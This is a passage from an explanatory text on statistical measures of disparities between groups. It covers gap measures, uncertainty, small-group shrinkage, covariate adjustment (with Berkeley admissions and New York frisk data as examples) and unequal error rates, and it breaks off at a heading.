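With a minimum approval rate of 85 percent, group A has no shortfall and group B has a shortfall of 5 points. If the lender cut group A's approval rate to 80 percent, the difference between the groups would disappear, even though nobody in group B had gained anything. The shortfall measure would show that group A was now also 5 points below the minimum.

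### Summarising more than two groups

With many groups, the simplest summary is the highest rate minus the lowest. An alternative is the average distance from the overall rate:

$$M = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - \bar p|.$$

Here p̄ is the rate for all groups combined, and w_k is the weight on group k. The weights can be the groups' population shares, or they can be equal.

Suppose three groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of a population and have approval rates of 90, 80 and 60 percent. The overall rate is 84 percent, and the range between the highest and lowest rates is 30 points. The average distance from the overall rate is 7.2 points with population weights and 11.3 points with equal weights. Because population weights count every person equally, a small group can do badly with little effect on the result. Equal weights give that group as much influence as any other, so each of its members counts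 more than a member of a larger group. Kirkby and colleagues call the choice of weights a value judgement.

Their data also show that two countries can have similar ranges even when one has more regions far behind. Vaccination rates in the best and worst regions differed by 62 points in Cambodia and 67 in Ethiopia. The average distance, weighting regions equally, was 8 points in Cambodia and 19 in Ethiopia, because Cambodia had a single region far behind while Ethiopia had several.

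The range also tends to grow with the number of groups. It was under 20 points in 30 of the 49 countries with ten or fewer regions, but in only 4 of the 38 countries with more. It is therefore risky to compare the ranges of countries with different numbers of regions, or of companies that sort their staff into different numbers of categories.

### Which measure suits which purpose

A difference is easy to explain and useful for planning a response, because multiplying it by the size of the group gives a number of people. A ratio is more informative when an outcome is rare. If a surgical complication affects 1 in 1,000 patients in one group and 3 in 1,000 in another, the difference of 0.2 percentage points looks negligible, but a threefold risk is a good reason to look for a cause. Shortfalls suit goods that everyone should have, such as clean water. Summaries across many groups are mainly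 useful for following a trend or comparing places.

Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) point out in *Measuring health disparities* that absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose the rate of a disease falls from 20 to 8 percent in one group and from 10 to 3 percent in another. The difference halves, from 10 points to 5, but the ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.7. The difference matters more to someone concerned with how many extra people are ill, and the ratio to someone concerned with how unequal the groups' chances are, so more data would not settle which to use.

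Sometimes neither measure follows what the researcher is interested in. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes a hypothetical test in which lowering the pass mark shrinks the gap in pass rates from 17 points to 8. Two bell curves of equal width, half a standard deviation apart, reproduce those figures:

| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Difference | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates |
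|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, original mark | 80% | 63% | 17 points | 0.79 | 1.9 |
| Pass rate, lower mark | 95% | 87% | 8 points | 0.92 | 2.6 |

An employer could go from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it just by lowering the pass mark, even though nobody's score changed and the ratio of failure rates rose. The lower mark lets more people pass, which may matter a great deal to them, but it is not evidence that the groups' scores have become more alike.

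A writer can often find a measure that supports the conclusion they want, so *When the technical is also normative* recommends that analysts state the value judgements behind their choice of measure. Reviews usually recommend reporting both absolute and relative gaps, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, though many studies still report only relative ones. Reporting each group's rate and size is even better, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

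### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose 10 people in a random sample of 50 have the outcome, a rate of 20 percent. The standard error describes how much such a rate typically varies from one sample to another:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.057.$$

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Here that is about 11 percentage points, so the interval runs from 9 to 31 percent. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many people, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

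This formula is unreliable for very small groups. If none of 6 people has the outcome, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 0 to 39 percent.

The standard error of a difference combines those of the two rates:

$$s_D = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}.$$

Raghavan and Kim describe two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67 at both, so both fail the four-fifths rule. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the opposite direction. The difference in hiring rates is 10 percentage points at both firms, give or take 12 at the large one and 38 at the small one. Both intervals include zero, so even the large firm's 200 applicants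 are too few to rule out chance by the usual standard.

The four-fifths rule ignores this uncertainty. An employer that gave every applicant a 25 percent chance of selection, and had 100 applicants from each of two groups, would still fail it more than a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule can often produce large errors of both kinds, flagging fair procedures and missing unfair ones. The EEOC's text does allow for small numbers and suggests looking at results over a longer period.

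These formulas assume that the n cases are independent. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, analysed how accurately five commercial systems transcribed the speech of Black and White men and women. The data contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, and a system that mistranscribes a speaker once will probably do so again. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found apparent evidence that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones, but this evidence disappeared when they first averaged over each speaker's recordings. Mortgage data have the same problem when one household applies to several lenders.

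A researcher who has every application a lender received knows the denial rates exactly, so a description of those applications doesn't need an uncertainty interval. An interval becomes relevant when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about how the lender makes decisions, because the same process would have produced somewhat different denial rates with a different year's applicants.

### Detectable gaps and large gaps

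A gap is statistically significant, in the usual sense, if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With a million applications from each group, denial rates of 12.0 and 12.2 percent differ by 0.2 points, plus or minus 0.09 points. That gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it amounts to 2 more denials per 1,000 applications. At the small firm above, a 10-point gap would be serious if it were real, but there is too little data to detect it.

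Whether a gap is statistically significant also depends on how high or low the rates are. Raghavan and Kim note that distinguishing 0.1 percent from 5.1 percent takes less data than distinguishing 50 percent from 55 percent, because rates near 50 percent vary more from sample to sample. Selectivity therefore affects significance tests too, just as it makes the four-fifths ratio hard to interpret.

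Failing to detect a gap is not evidence of equality, though people often read it that way. Herlihy and colleagues also studied a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. They detected no variation between groups in how often it missed patients who returned. But the intervals were very wide, so they concluded that the sample was too small to tell whether the model served every group equally well. To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to say how large a gap would matter and show that the whole interval lies below that size.

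### Small groups and many comparisons

Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 patients from the diabetes records. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Crossing four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes gave 32 groups, 8 of which had fewer than 10 people. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

More groups also mean more chances for a false alarm. If no true gaps exist and each of m independent tests has a 5 percent chance of finding one anyway, the chance of at least one false alarm is

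$$1 - 0.95^m.$$

If the groups don't truly differ and each test uses a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent for 20 independent tests and 81 percent for 32. Comparing every pair among 32 groups takes 496 tests, which would yield about 25 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For 32 tests, each interval must extend about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the group of 50 with a 20 percent rate has a margin of 18 points instead of 11. The correction prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to find. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among reported gaps. That seems reasonable for a first screening, where a false alarm only leads to a second look.

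Picking out the group with the worst observed rate exaggerates its gap. Suppose 32 groups of 25 people all have a true rate of 20 percent. There is a 78 percent chance that at least one will show a rate of 36 percent or more, and an analyst who noticed only that group would report a large gap. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that small groups are both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. Algorithms that search for hidden groups make this worse, since they may try thousands of combinations. Analysts can avoid the problem by choosing the groups before looking at the outcomes, or by finding a group in one set of data and measuring its gap in another.

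### Borrowing strength from other groups

A rate based on 6 people is nearly useless alone, but other groups contain relevant information. If a hospital's readmission rate rises steadily with age in every large group, it probably does so among Hispanic women too. Survey statisticians call the use of such information *small area estimation*, because they developed it for places where a national survey had reached few people. Its standard method is the Fay–Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Given the model's parameters, its estimate for group i is

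$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i\, z_i + (1 - \gamma_i)\, m_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}.$$

The group's own rate is z_i, and m_i is the rate that a regression fitted to all the groups predicts for it. The weight on the group's own rate, γ_i, depends on two variances. The first, d_i, is the square of the standard error of z_i, and is large when the group is small. The second, σ², measures how far the groups' true rates typically lie from the predictions, and the model estimates it from all the groups together. The weight is lower when the group's own rate is imprecise and higher when the predictions are poor.

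If the group of 50 has a rate of 20 percent and the regression predicts 30 percent, d is 32 in squared percentage points. If true rates typically lie about 4 points from the predictions, σ² is 16, the weight is 16/48, or one third, and the estimate is 26.7 percent. For a group of 800 with the same rate and prediction, d is 2, the weight is 0.89, and the estimate is 21.1 percent.

Statisticians call this pull towards the prediction *shrinkage*. It reduces the average error over all the groups, but it can hide a group that really is different. Suppose a lender refuses half the applicants in a group of 25, where the regression predicts 20 percent and σ² is again 16. Then d is 100, the weight is 0.14, and the estimated rate is 24 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 17 to 31 percent, far below the observed 50. Because the other groups all lie near their predictions, the model gives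 almost no probability to a group this extreme.

Shrinkage is a particular worry for intersectional groups. If the regression predicts a rate for Black women by adding an effect of race to an effect of sex, shrinkage pulls the estimate towards what it would be if nothing distinctive happened to Black women. In the speech data, Herlihy and colleagues found that their method lowered the error rate for Black men, who had the highest, and raised it for White women, who had the lowest, so the estimated gap between them shrank. It is safer to publish each group's own rate beside the shrunken one and to collect more data where the two are far apart.

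### Testing the method on AI systems and on social groups

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested several versions of this method on data where they already knew every true rate. The data showed whether Microsoft's language model phi-4 had correctly answered each of 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They estimated the model's accuracy on each type as if they knew only a random tenth of the results, about 27 questions of each type, and repeated this with 100 different samples.

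| Estimate of accuracy on each question type | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The type's own sampled rate | 8.2 points |
| Shrunk towards a common average | 8.0 points |
| Shrunk towards a prediction from how hard earlier models found that type | 6.7 points |
| The same, after correcting the sampled rate for unusually hard or easy questions | 6.1 points |
| The same, also borrowing more from types in the same benchmark | 5.9 points |

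Across all the versions compared, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93 to 95 percent of the time. Most of the improvement came from a good prediction. Shrinkage towards a common average barely helped, because phi-4's accuracy varied so much between types that σ² was large, and the formula therefore kept most of the weight on each type's own rate.

In their other test, Kawano and colleagues used 68,371 responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. The responses came from 21 language models and were divided into 63 categories by model and type of conversation. With a tenth of the ratings, the best version reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. It used facts about each response, such as its length, and another AI model's guesses at the ratings. In the quarter of categories with the least precise ratings, the average width of the intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

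Analysts normally don't know the true rates, so they can't tell which version is best. Kawano and colleagues set aside parts of the sample in turn and check each version's estimates against them. The rates in those parts are noisy too, and an uncorrected check made the chosen version's error look four times as large as it was. Their corrected check overstated the error by only 7 percent on average.

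None of these categories is a social group. Earlier models' results reveal how question types differ, but there may be no equally good predictor for groups of people. In more relevant work, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drew 20 samples of 5,000, and used them to estimate six measures of the readmission model's behaviour for the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex. Their method is a regression that penalises large departures from a common rate. They also tried a simpler estimate that has the same weighted form as Fay–Herriot but uses the overall average as the prediction for every group.

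Both were much more accurate than the groups' own rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and they performed about equally well. So shrinkage towards a plain average, which hardly helped with phi-4, was enough here, probably because these groups differed less from one another, relative to the noise in their rates, than the question types did. Herlihy and colleagues tested only hospital and speech data, and they say other uses need their own validation.

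### Why more data does not cure a biased sample

Everything so far assumes that chance decided who entered the sample, with known probabilities. Kawano and colleagues used the rated conversations to show what happens when that assumption fails. Users had given an average rating of 81.7 to the responses they chose to continue with and 54.1 to the others. The researchers drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, and analysed them as if they were random.

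If the two kinds of response were equally common, the true average would be 67.9, but a sample of this kind would average about 63.8. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would bring the estimate closer to 63.8 and shrink the interval around it. In Kawano and colleagues' data, the bias remained as the samples grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value far less than 95 percent of the time.

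Adding an AI model's predictions does not solve this, because the analyst corrects them using the same biased sample. Weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of selection would solve it, but only if the analyst knows those chances. When complaints or a reviewer's interest determine which cases are examined, the analyst cannot estimate those chances from the examined cases alone.

Selection bias, like error in the recorded outcome, cancels out of a gap only if it is the same size in every group. Suppose a clinic surveys only patients who return for a second visit, and that dissatisfied patients in one group return because they have no other clinic to go to, while those in the other group go elsewhere. The clinic would then report a gap even if both groups were equally satisfied, and surveying more returning patients would make the gap look more certain without correcting it.

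## Deciding which differences between groups to adjust for

Even with complete records, researchers can report different gaps, because some compare everyone in each group and others compare only people who are alike in some respect. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example. In 1973 the university admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied and 35 percent of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Two years later, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women who had applied to the same department, and the gap largely vanished.

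| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Their combined rate was lower because half of the men, but only 7 percent of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox* when splitting the data makes a difference disappear or reverse. According to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), no one sued the university over these figures, although many retellings include a lawsuit.

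### Two departments, two correct answers

A smaller invented case removes the distracting details. A university has two departments, and each admits men and women at exactly the same rate.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to the easier department | 80% | 20% |
| Admission rate, easier department | 60% | 60% |
| Admission rate, harder department | 20% | 20% |
| Overall admission rate | 52% | 28% |

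The overall gap is 24 points, and the gap within each department is zero. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. An official checking whether admissions committees favour men would compare admission rates within departments. Someone asking whether women who apply to this university are as likely as men to get in would compare the overall rates. Overall, 28 percent of the women who apply are admitted.

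The university may also be partly responsible for the 24 points. A department is hard to enter when it has few places for its number of applicants, and the university decides how many places to fund. It could narrow the overall gap by moving money to the harder department, without any committee changing how it judges applications. Whether the difference in department choice is unfair depends on why men and women chose differently. They may have had different interests, or teachers may have steered girls away from the subjects that the easier department requires. The admissions table doesn't include the reasons for their choices.

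### Allowable covariates

In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, the epidemiologist John Jackson offers a way to make this choice openly. A covariate is any recorded characteristic other than the group and the outcome, and an *allowable* covariate is one that the researcher judges it fair to adjust for. The disparity includes all differences in the outcome between groups except those that allowable covariates produce.

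The adjustment is a standardisation, which means recomputing each group's rate as if the groups had the same mix of the allowable characteristics. For Black and White patients, the standardised disparity is

$$\sum_{a} E[Y \mid \text{Black}, a]\,P(a) \;-\; \sum_{a} E[Y \mid \text{White}, a]\,P(a).$$

The variable a is a value of the allowable covariates, such as an age bracket, and P(a) is the share of people with that value in a chosen standard population. The formula weights both groups by the same P(a), so a difference in the groups' ages can no longer contribute to the gap. With no allowable covariates, the formula reduces to the raw difference.

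The choice of standard population matters as well. Jackson uses everyone pooled together. In a worked example from the University of Pennsylvania, this gives Berkeley's six departments a rate of 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Other standards give other answers from the same table:

| Mix of departments | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Each sex's own | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| All applicants' | 38.8% | 42.9% |
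| Men's | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| Women's | 30.3% | 30.3% |

After adjustment for department, women are therefore ahead by 7 points, by 4, or not at all, depending on the standard used. This is because the difference between the sexes varies by department, and each standard gives the most weight to different departments. A researcher who reports only that "the gap adjusted for department" was 4 points has left out which standard was used, and readers need that to interpret the result.

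### Grounds for allowing a covariate

Jackson's running example uses hypothetical patients whose systolic blood pressure is at least 140 at their first visit. The outcome Y is 1 if a patient's pressure is still at least 140 six months later. The researcher also knows each patient's age, sex, education, insurance and initial blood pressure, whether they have diabetes, and whether the doctor intensified their treatment.

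Many health researchers adjust for age and sex because nobody can change them. Adjusting for age can greatly affect the measured disparity, because Black patients are typically younger than White patients and blood pressure is harder to control in older people. Suppose that among patients under 60, 40 percent of Black patients and 30 percent of White patients still have high blood pressure, and that the figures for older patients are 60 and 50 percent. If 70 percent of the Black patients but only 30 percent of the White patients are under 60, the overall rates are 46 and 44 percent. If half of each group were under 60, the rates would be 50 and 40 percent, and the gap would be 10 points instead of 2, matching the gap within each age group.

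One objection to relying on modifiability alone is that a health system can respond to factors it cannot change, such as age or genes, for instance by developing cancer drugs for particular genetic profiles. If it responds well only to the profiles common in one group, the resulting difference in survival looks like a failure of the system. Jackson therefore suggests that not adjusting for an innate factor works best when the marginalised group is at a disadvantage on it. Following this advice always gives the larger of the adjusted and unadjusted gaps. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid missing an injustice, but it would make comparisons between hospitals unreliable, because one hospital's gap might include the effects of age while another's did not.

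Another basis for choosing what to adjust for is what Jackson calls the social contract, the criteria that a society has agreed should govern who gets a good. Doctors are supposed to decide on treatment according to clinical need, so blood pressure and diabetes are allowable when the gap concerns treatment. Education and private insurance are not, because they are not supposed to affect the decision. But a researcher may question an agreed criterion. For example, doctors deciding whom to list for an organ transplant often consider whether the patient has family or friends to help with recovery. A researcher who suspects that this criterion keeps Black patients off the list should not adjust for it, so that the measured gap includes its contribution.

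The same covariate can have different roles in one study, as Jackson's recommendations for the blood pressure example show.

| Characteristic | Gap in blood pressure control after six months | Gap in decisions to intensify treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Adjust | Adjust |
| Diabetes and initial blood pressure | Do not adjust | Adjust |
| Education and private insurance | Do not adjust | Do not adjust |

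Diabetes is a proper reason for treating two patients differently, so researchers can adjust for it when comparing the treatment that groups receive. But diabetes is more common among Black patients partly because they have faced more barriers to care, and doctors can manage its effects. Adjusting for it when comparing blood pressure control would therefore remove from the measured disparity some of the difference that the health system ought to reduce.

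The purpose of the measurement can reverse that decision. If a regulator ranked clinics by their blood pressure results without adjusting for diabetes, clinics with many diabetic patients would score badly, and some might start avoiding such patients, so diabetes should be allowable for the ranking. Both choices are consistent with the facts, because the regulator wants to know how well each clinic does with the patients it has, while a researcher studying the population wants to know how much worse one group fares.

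### Need, preference and the raw difference

A definition from the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, applies the same idea to health care. Under this definition, a disparity does not include any difference in services that results from different health needs or preferences. In this invented example, each group has the same number of patients with arthritis, and the treatment is an operation.

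| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with severe arthritis | 40% | 20% |
| Operation rate, severe cases | 50% | 70% |
| Operation rate, mild cases | 10% | 10% |
| Operation rate, all patients | 26% | 22% |
| Operation rate, same mix of severity | 22% | 28% |

Under the Institute's definition, Black patients receive less care than White patients, by 6 points, because severely ill Black patients are less likely to have the operation than equally ill White patients. The raw difference suggests that Black patients receive slightly more care. Poverty or poor insurance might account for the 6-point gap, but the gap would still count as a disparity under this definition, since neither is a need or a preference.

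Deciding whether to adjust for patients' preferences is harder than deciding whether to adjust for their needs. Most people would respect a patient's choice to turn down an operation because of a religious belief. But another patient may refuse because a doctor explained the operation badly or because earlier treatment left them distrustful. In a randomized experiment, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were assigned to a Black doctor, so at least some refusals depend on how the health system provides care. Adjusting for every recorded refusal would leave out of the measured disparity differences that the system helped to produce.

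### Leaving out too much or adjusting for too much

Omitting a legitimate factor can make a fair decision-maker look unfair. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a loan officer who considers whether applicants have paid their past debts. If payment history differs by race but is missing from the data, a comparison that adjusts for everything else will show a racial gap even if the officer treats equally reliable applicants alike. This is called *omitted-variable bias*, and it is hard to avoid because researchers rarely have all the information the decision-maker had.

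Adding covariates can cause the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls *included-variable bias*. Ayres illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The court found that having a diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement unlawful, whatever the company's motive.

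Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a simple model of this in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. The company promotes nobody without a diploma, and people with diplomas have a better chance the more experience they have. For example, suppose that 30 percent of Black employees and 70 percent of White employees have diplomas, that the groups are equally experienced, and that the company promotes half of those with diplomas. It then promotes 15 percent of Black employees and 35 percent of White employees. Adjusting for experience leaves the 20-point gap unchanged. Adjusting for the diploma as well reduces the gap to zero, because employees with the same experience and diploma status have the same chance whatever their race. The zero is accurate, but it doesn't justify the diploma requirement, because adjusting for diplomas removes the effect of the rule being assessed.

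Redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, is an even clearer example. A researcher who compared Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood could find no gap, even though lenders were using the neighbourhood to exclude Black borrowers.

The terms used for adjustment can hide this problem. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) describes the part of a gap that observed characteristics account for as "explainable". Its example is a gap in credit approval between men and women that may disappear after controlling for income and credit score. This kind of explanation shows where the gap arises in the data but does not justify it. If employers pay women less for the same work, adjusting for income leaves the effect of that unfairness out of the reported credit gap.

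### Adjusting only for risk

Sorting covariates into allowable and non-allowable becomes difficult when there are many of them and each is partly relevant and partly a stand-in for race. A postal code, for example, may help predict whether someone will repay a loan, but it is also a good guide to their race. Jung and colleagues propose a three-step method called *risk-adjusted regression*, which adjusts for each covariate only to the extent that it helps predict an outcome the decision-maker may legitimately care about. They apply it to frisks, in which a police officer pats down someone's clothing to look for a weapon.

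1. Use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate each person's risk. Here, that is the probability that a frisk would find a weapon.
2. Compare how often officers frisk people of different races who have the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if officers had relevant information that is missing from the records.

For the comparison in step 2, let p be the probability that an officer frisks a person from group c whose estimated risk is μ. The regression is

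$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_c + g(\mu).$$

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds of a frisk, and g is a curve fitted to the data that lets the odds vary with risk. The researcher sets θ to zero for White people, so e^θ for another group is the ratio of that group's odds to the odds for White people of the same risk. A covariate can affect this comparison only through μ. In the diploma case, where job performance takes the place of weapons, a diploma that did not predict performance would leave μ unchanged, so the gap it caused would still appear in the comparison.

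Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk, Black compared with White | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic compared with White |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| All recorded details | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
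| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for every detail shrank the gap, but adjusting for risk alone enlarged it because the White people whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. The researchers estimated that 2.7 percent of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people. If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked White people more often. The full set of details included entries such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but did little to predict a weapon. Adjusting for such an entry means accepting it as a good reason for a frisk.

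The researchers also simulated stops in which race had no direct influence on who was frisked. Adjusting for all the details then showed almost no gap, which correctly indicated that the simulated officers did not react to race itself. But the true risk-adjusted ratios were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, and the new method recovered them almost exactly. These disparities arose because the simulated officers relied on details that correlated with race but poorly predicted who had a weapon, as Duke Power had relied on diplomas.

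### Where risk adjustment fails

The records include whether someone had a weapon only if an officer frisked them. If officers frisked people partly because they answered nervously but didn't record the nervousness, the model couldn't distinguish those people from people who stayed calm, and it would overstate the risk of the calm ones. Jung and colleagues tested for this by assuming an unrecorded factor that could up to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of a frisk than White people of the same risk. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust, but it applies only to people police had already stopped and doesn't account for any discrimination in the stops themselves.

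The method also requires a single aim that a researcher can measure. A police department might argue that a weapon near a school is more dangerous than one elsewhere, or that frisking low-risk people deters crime in some neighbourhoods. The researcher can add location to the regression, as in the last row of the table. But location is related to race, so adding it may bring back the included-variable bias that the method was meant to remove.

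Adjusting for a badly chosen aim is worse because it can hide a disparity. The hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs put forward everyone above the same score, so a researcher who adjusted for predicted cost would have found no racial gap in who was put forward. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. Adjusting for a correctly measured risk can also be controversial. If past discrimination left Black families with less wealth and therefore a higher risk of default, adjusting for that risk means treating the resulting loan refusals as justified. That may be appropriate in a case against one lender, but it is a poor way to measure how fairly a society distributes credit.

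A single ratio can also conceal a gap that changes direction with risk. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but frisked high-risk Black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. Suppose the frisk rates at low risk are 50 percent for Hispanic people and 45 percent for Black people, and the rates at high risk are 55 and 65 percent. If 80 percent of the standard population is low-risk, the average rates are 51 percent for Hispanic people and 49 percent for Black people. If half is low-risk, they are 52.5 and 55 percent. Which group appears worse off therefore depends on the weight given to each risk level, and Jung and colleagues note that the law has not settled how to choose these weights.

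Analysts must also decide whether to include race in the risk model. Leaving out a protected attribute can distort the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overstates women's risk. But Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) warn in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that including race can hide decision-makers' use of race as a shortcut for judging risk, because their decisions would match the model's estimates and so appear justified.

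Grossman and colleagues add that a risk-adjusted gap does not identify a better policy, though a plaintiff in an American disparate impact case may have to identify one. They examined about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022, in which officers made discretionary searches of 20 percent of the Black people stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the White people. After finding gaps that risk did not account for, they tried a rule of searching everyone above a set level of estimated risk. Some versions of this rule would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. However, police may not be able to follow such a rule in practice, because an officer at the roadside may not be able to calculate the estimates.

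### Whether adjustment brings back the counterfactual

Women's standardised admission rate averages the rates women actually had in each department, using men's choices of department as the weights. In the two-department example, it is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent. Describing it as the rate women would have had if they had applied to the same departments as men makes it sound like a counterfactual. It becomes a prediction when someone also assumes that the 60 and 20 percent rates would stay the same if women changed their applications. They probably would not, since a department with a fixed number of places has to reject more people when more apply.

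Calling an adjusted gap "the effect of race" requires further assumptions, including that no relevant factor is missing, as *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* notes. Even with nothing missing, the researcher would have to say what changing a person's race means. Jung and colleagues doubt that anyone can define such an effect rigorously, and say they are not estimating it. Their risk estimates do involve a counterfactual about what an officer would find by frisking someone, but an officer can find that out by frisking the person.

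Automated decision systems are a partial exception because, as d'Alessandro and colleagues point out, when an auditor knows every input, no hidden characteristic can be responsible for the remaining difference. The auditor can submit the same file twice, changing only the entry for race, and compare the results. This test shows how that entry affects the system's output, but not how the applicant's race influenced the other entries in the file. It also can't be used on a loan officer who has met the applicant.

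### Who is left in an adjusted comparison

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to "adjusting for" features that correlate with a social category. They think it rests on the same mistake as causal diagrams of sex. If an association with certain subjects is part of what it is to be a woman, then comparing men and women within one department compares ordinary members of one group with unusual members of the other, and so fails to isolate sex.

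Berkeley's department A shows how much can depend on those unusual members. Of the applicants to the six departments, 31 percent of the men but only 6 percent of the women applied there. Standardising to all applicants gives the department 21 percent of the weight in both the men's and women's rates, more than three times its share of women's applications. Women's admission rate there was 20 points higher than men's, which accounts for almost all of their 4-point lead in the standardised rates, because the smaller differences in the other departments nearly cancel out. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been exceptionally well prepared, since few women chose it. Their 82 percent admission rate is therefore weak evidence about how the department would have treated a larger and more typical group.

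The objection applies only to some covariates. Black patients' younger average age is not part of what it means to be Black, so comparing patients of the same age does not make them unrepresentative in that way. Comparisons within a department are also still useful, because the 108 women were real applicants and the department owed them a fair decision. The objection is strongest against treating the adjusted figure as a fact about women in general.

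In the extreme case, one group has no members at some value of the covariate. If no women had applied to department A, the standardisation formula would have lacked an admission rate for them there. A researcher could drop the department, which would exclude nearly a third of the men, or guess the missing rate with a model. Publishing the number of people from each group behind every adjusted comparison at least lets readers see when a conclusion depends on a small group, such as the 108 women who did apply to department A.

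## What unequal error rates and success rates do not show

Researchers also compare how well a decision rule or predictive model works for each group. For example, they might compare how often police searches of Black and White drivers find contraband, or how often a risk score wrongly labels members of each group as dangerous. These comparisons don't require a counterfactual about anyone's race. But even an accurate rule that treats everyone alike can produce large gaps in these rates between groups.

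Suppose police stop 200 drivers from each of two groups, A and B, and officers know each driver's exact risk of carrying contraband, such as illegal drugs. They search everyone whose risk is at least 20 percent. In each group, 100 drivers have a risk of 5 percent. The other 100 have a risk of 25 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, carrying contraband | 25 | 60 |
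| Searched, carrying nothing | 75 | 40 |
| Not searched, carrying contraband | 5 | 5 |
| Not searched, carrying nothing | 95 | 95 |
| Success rate: share of searches that find contraband | 25% | 60% |
| False positive rate: share of innocent drivers searched | 44% | 30% |
| True positive rate: share of carriers searched | 83% | 92% |

Police search drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is above 20 percent, so two drivers with the same risk get the same treatment whichever group they belong to. Yet searches of group A fail more often than searches of group B, and police search a larger share of group A's innocent drivers and catch a smaller share of its drivers who carry contraband. All three gaps arise because group A's riskier drivers are just above the 20 percent threshold, while group B's are far above it.

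### Becker's outcome test

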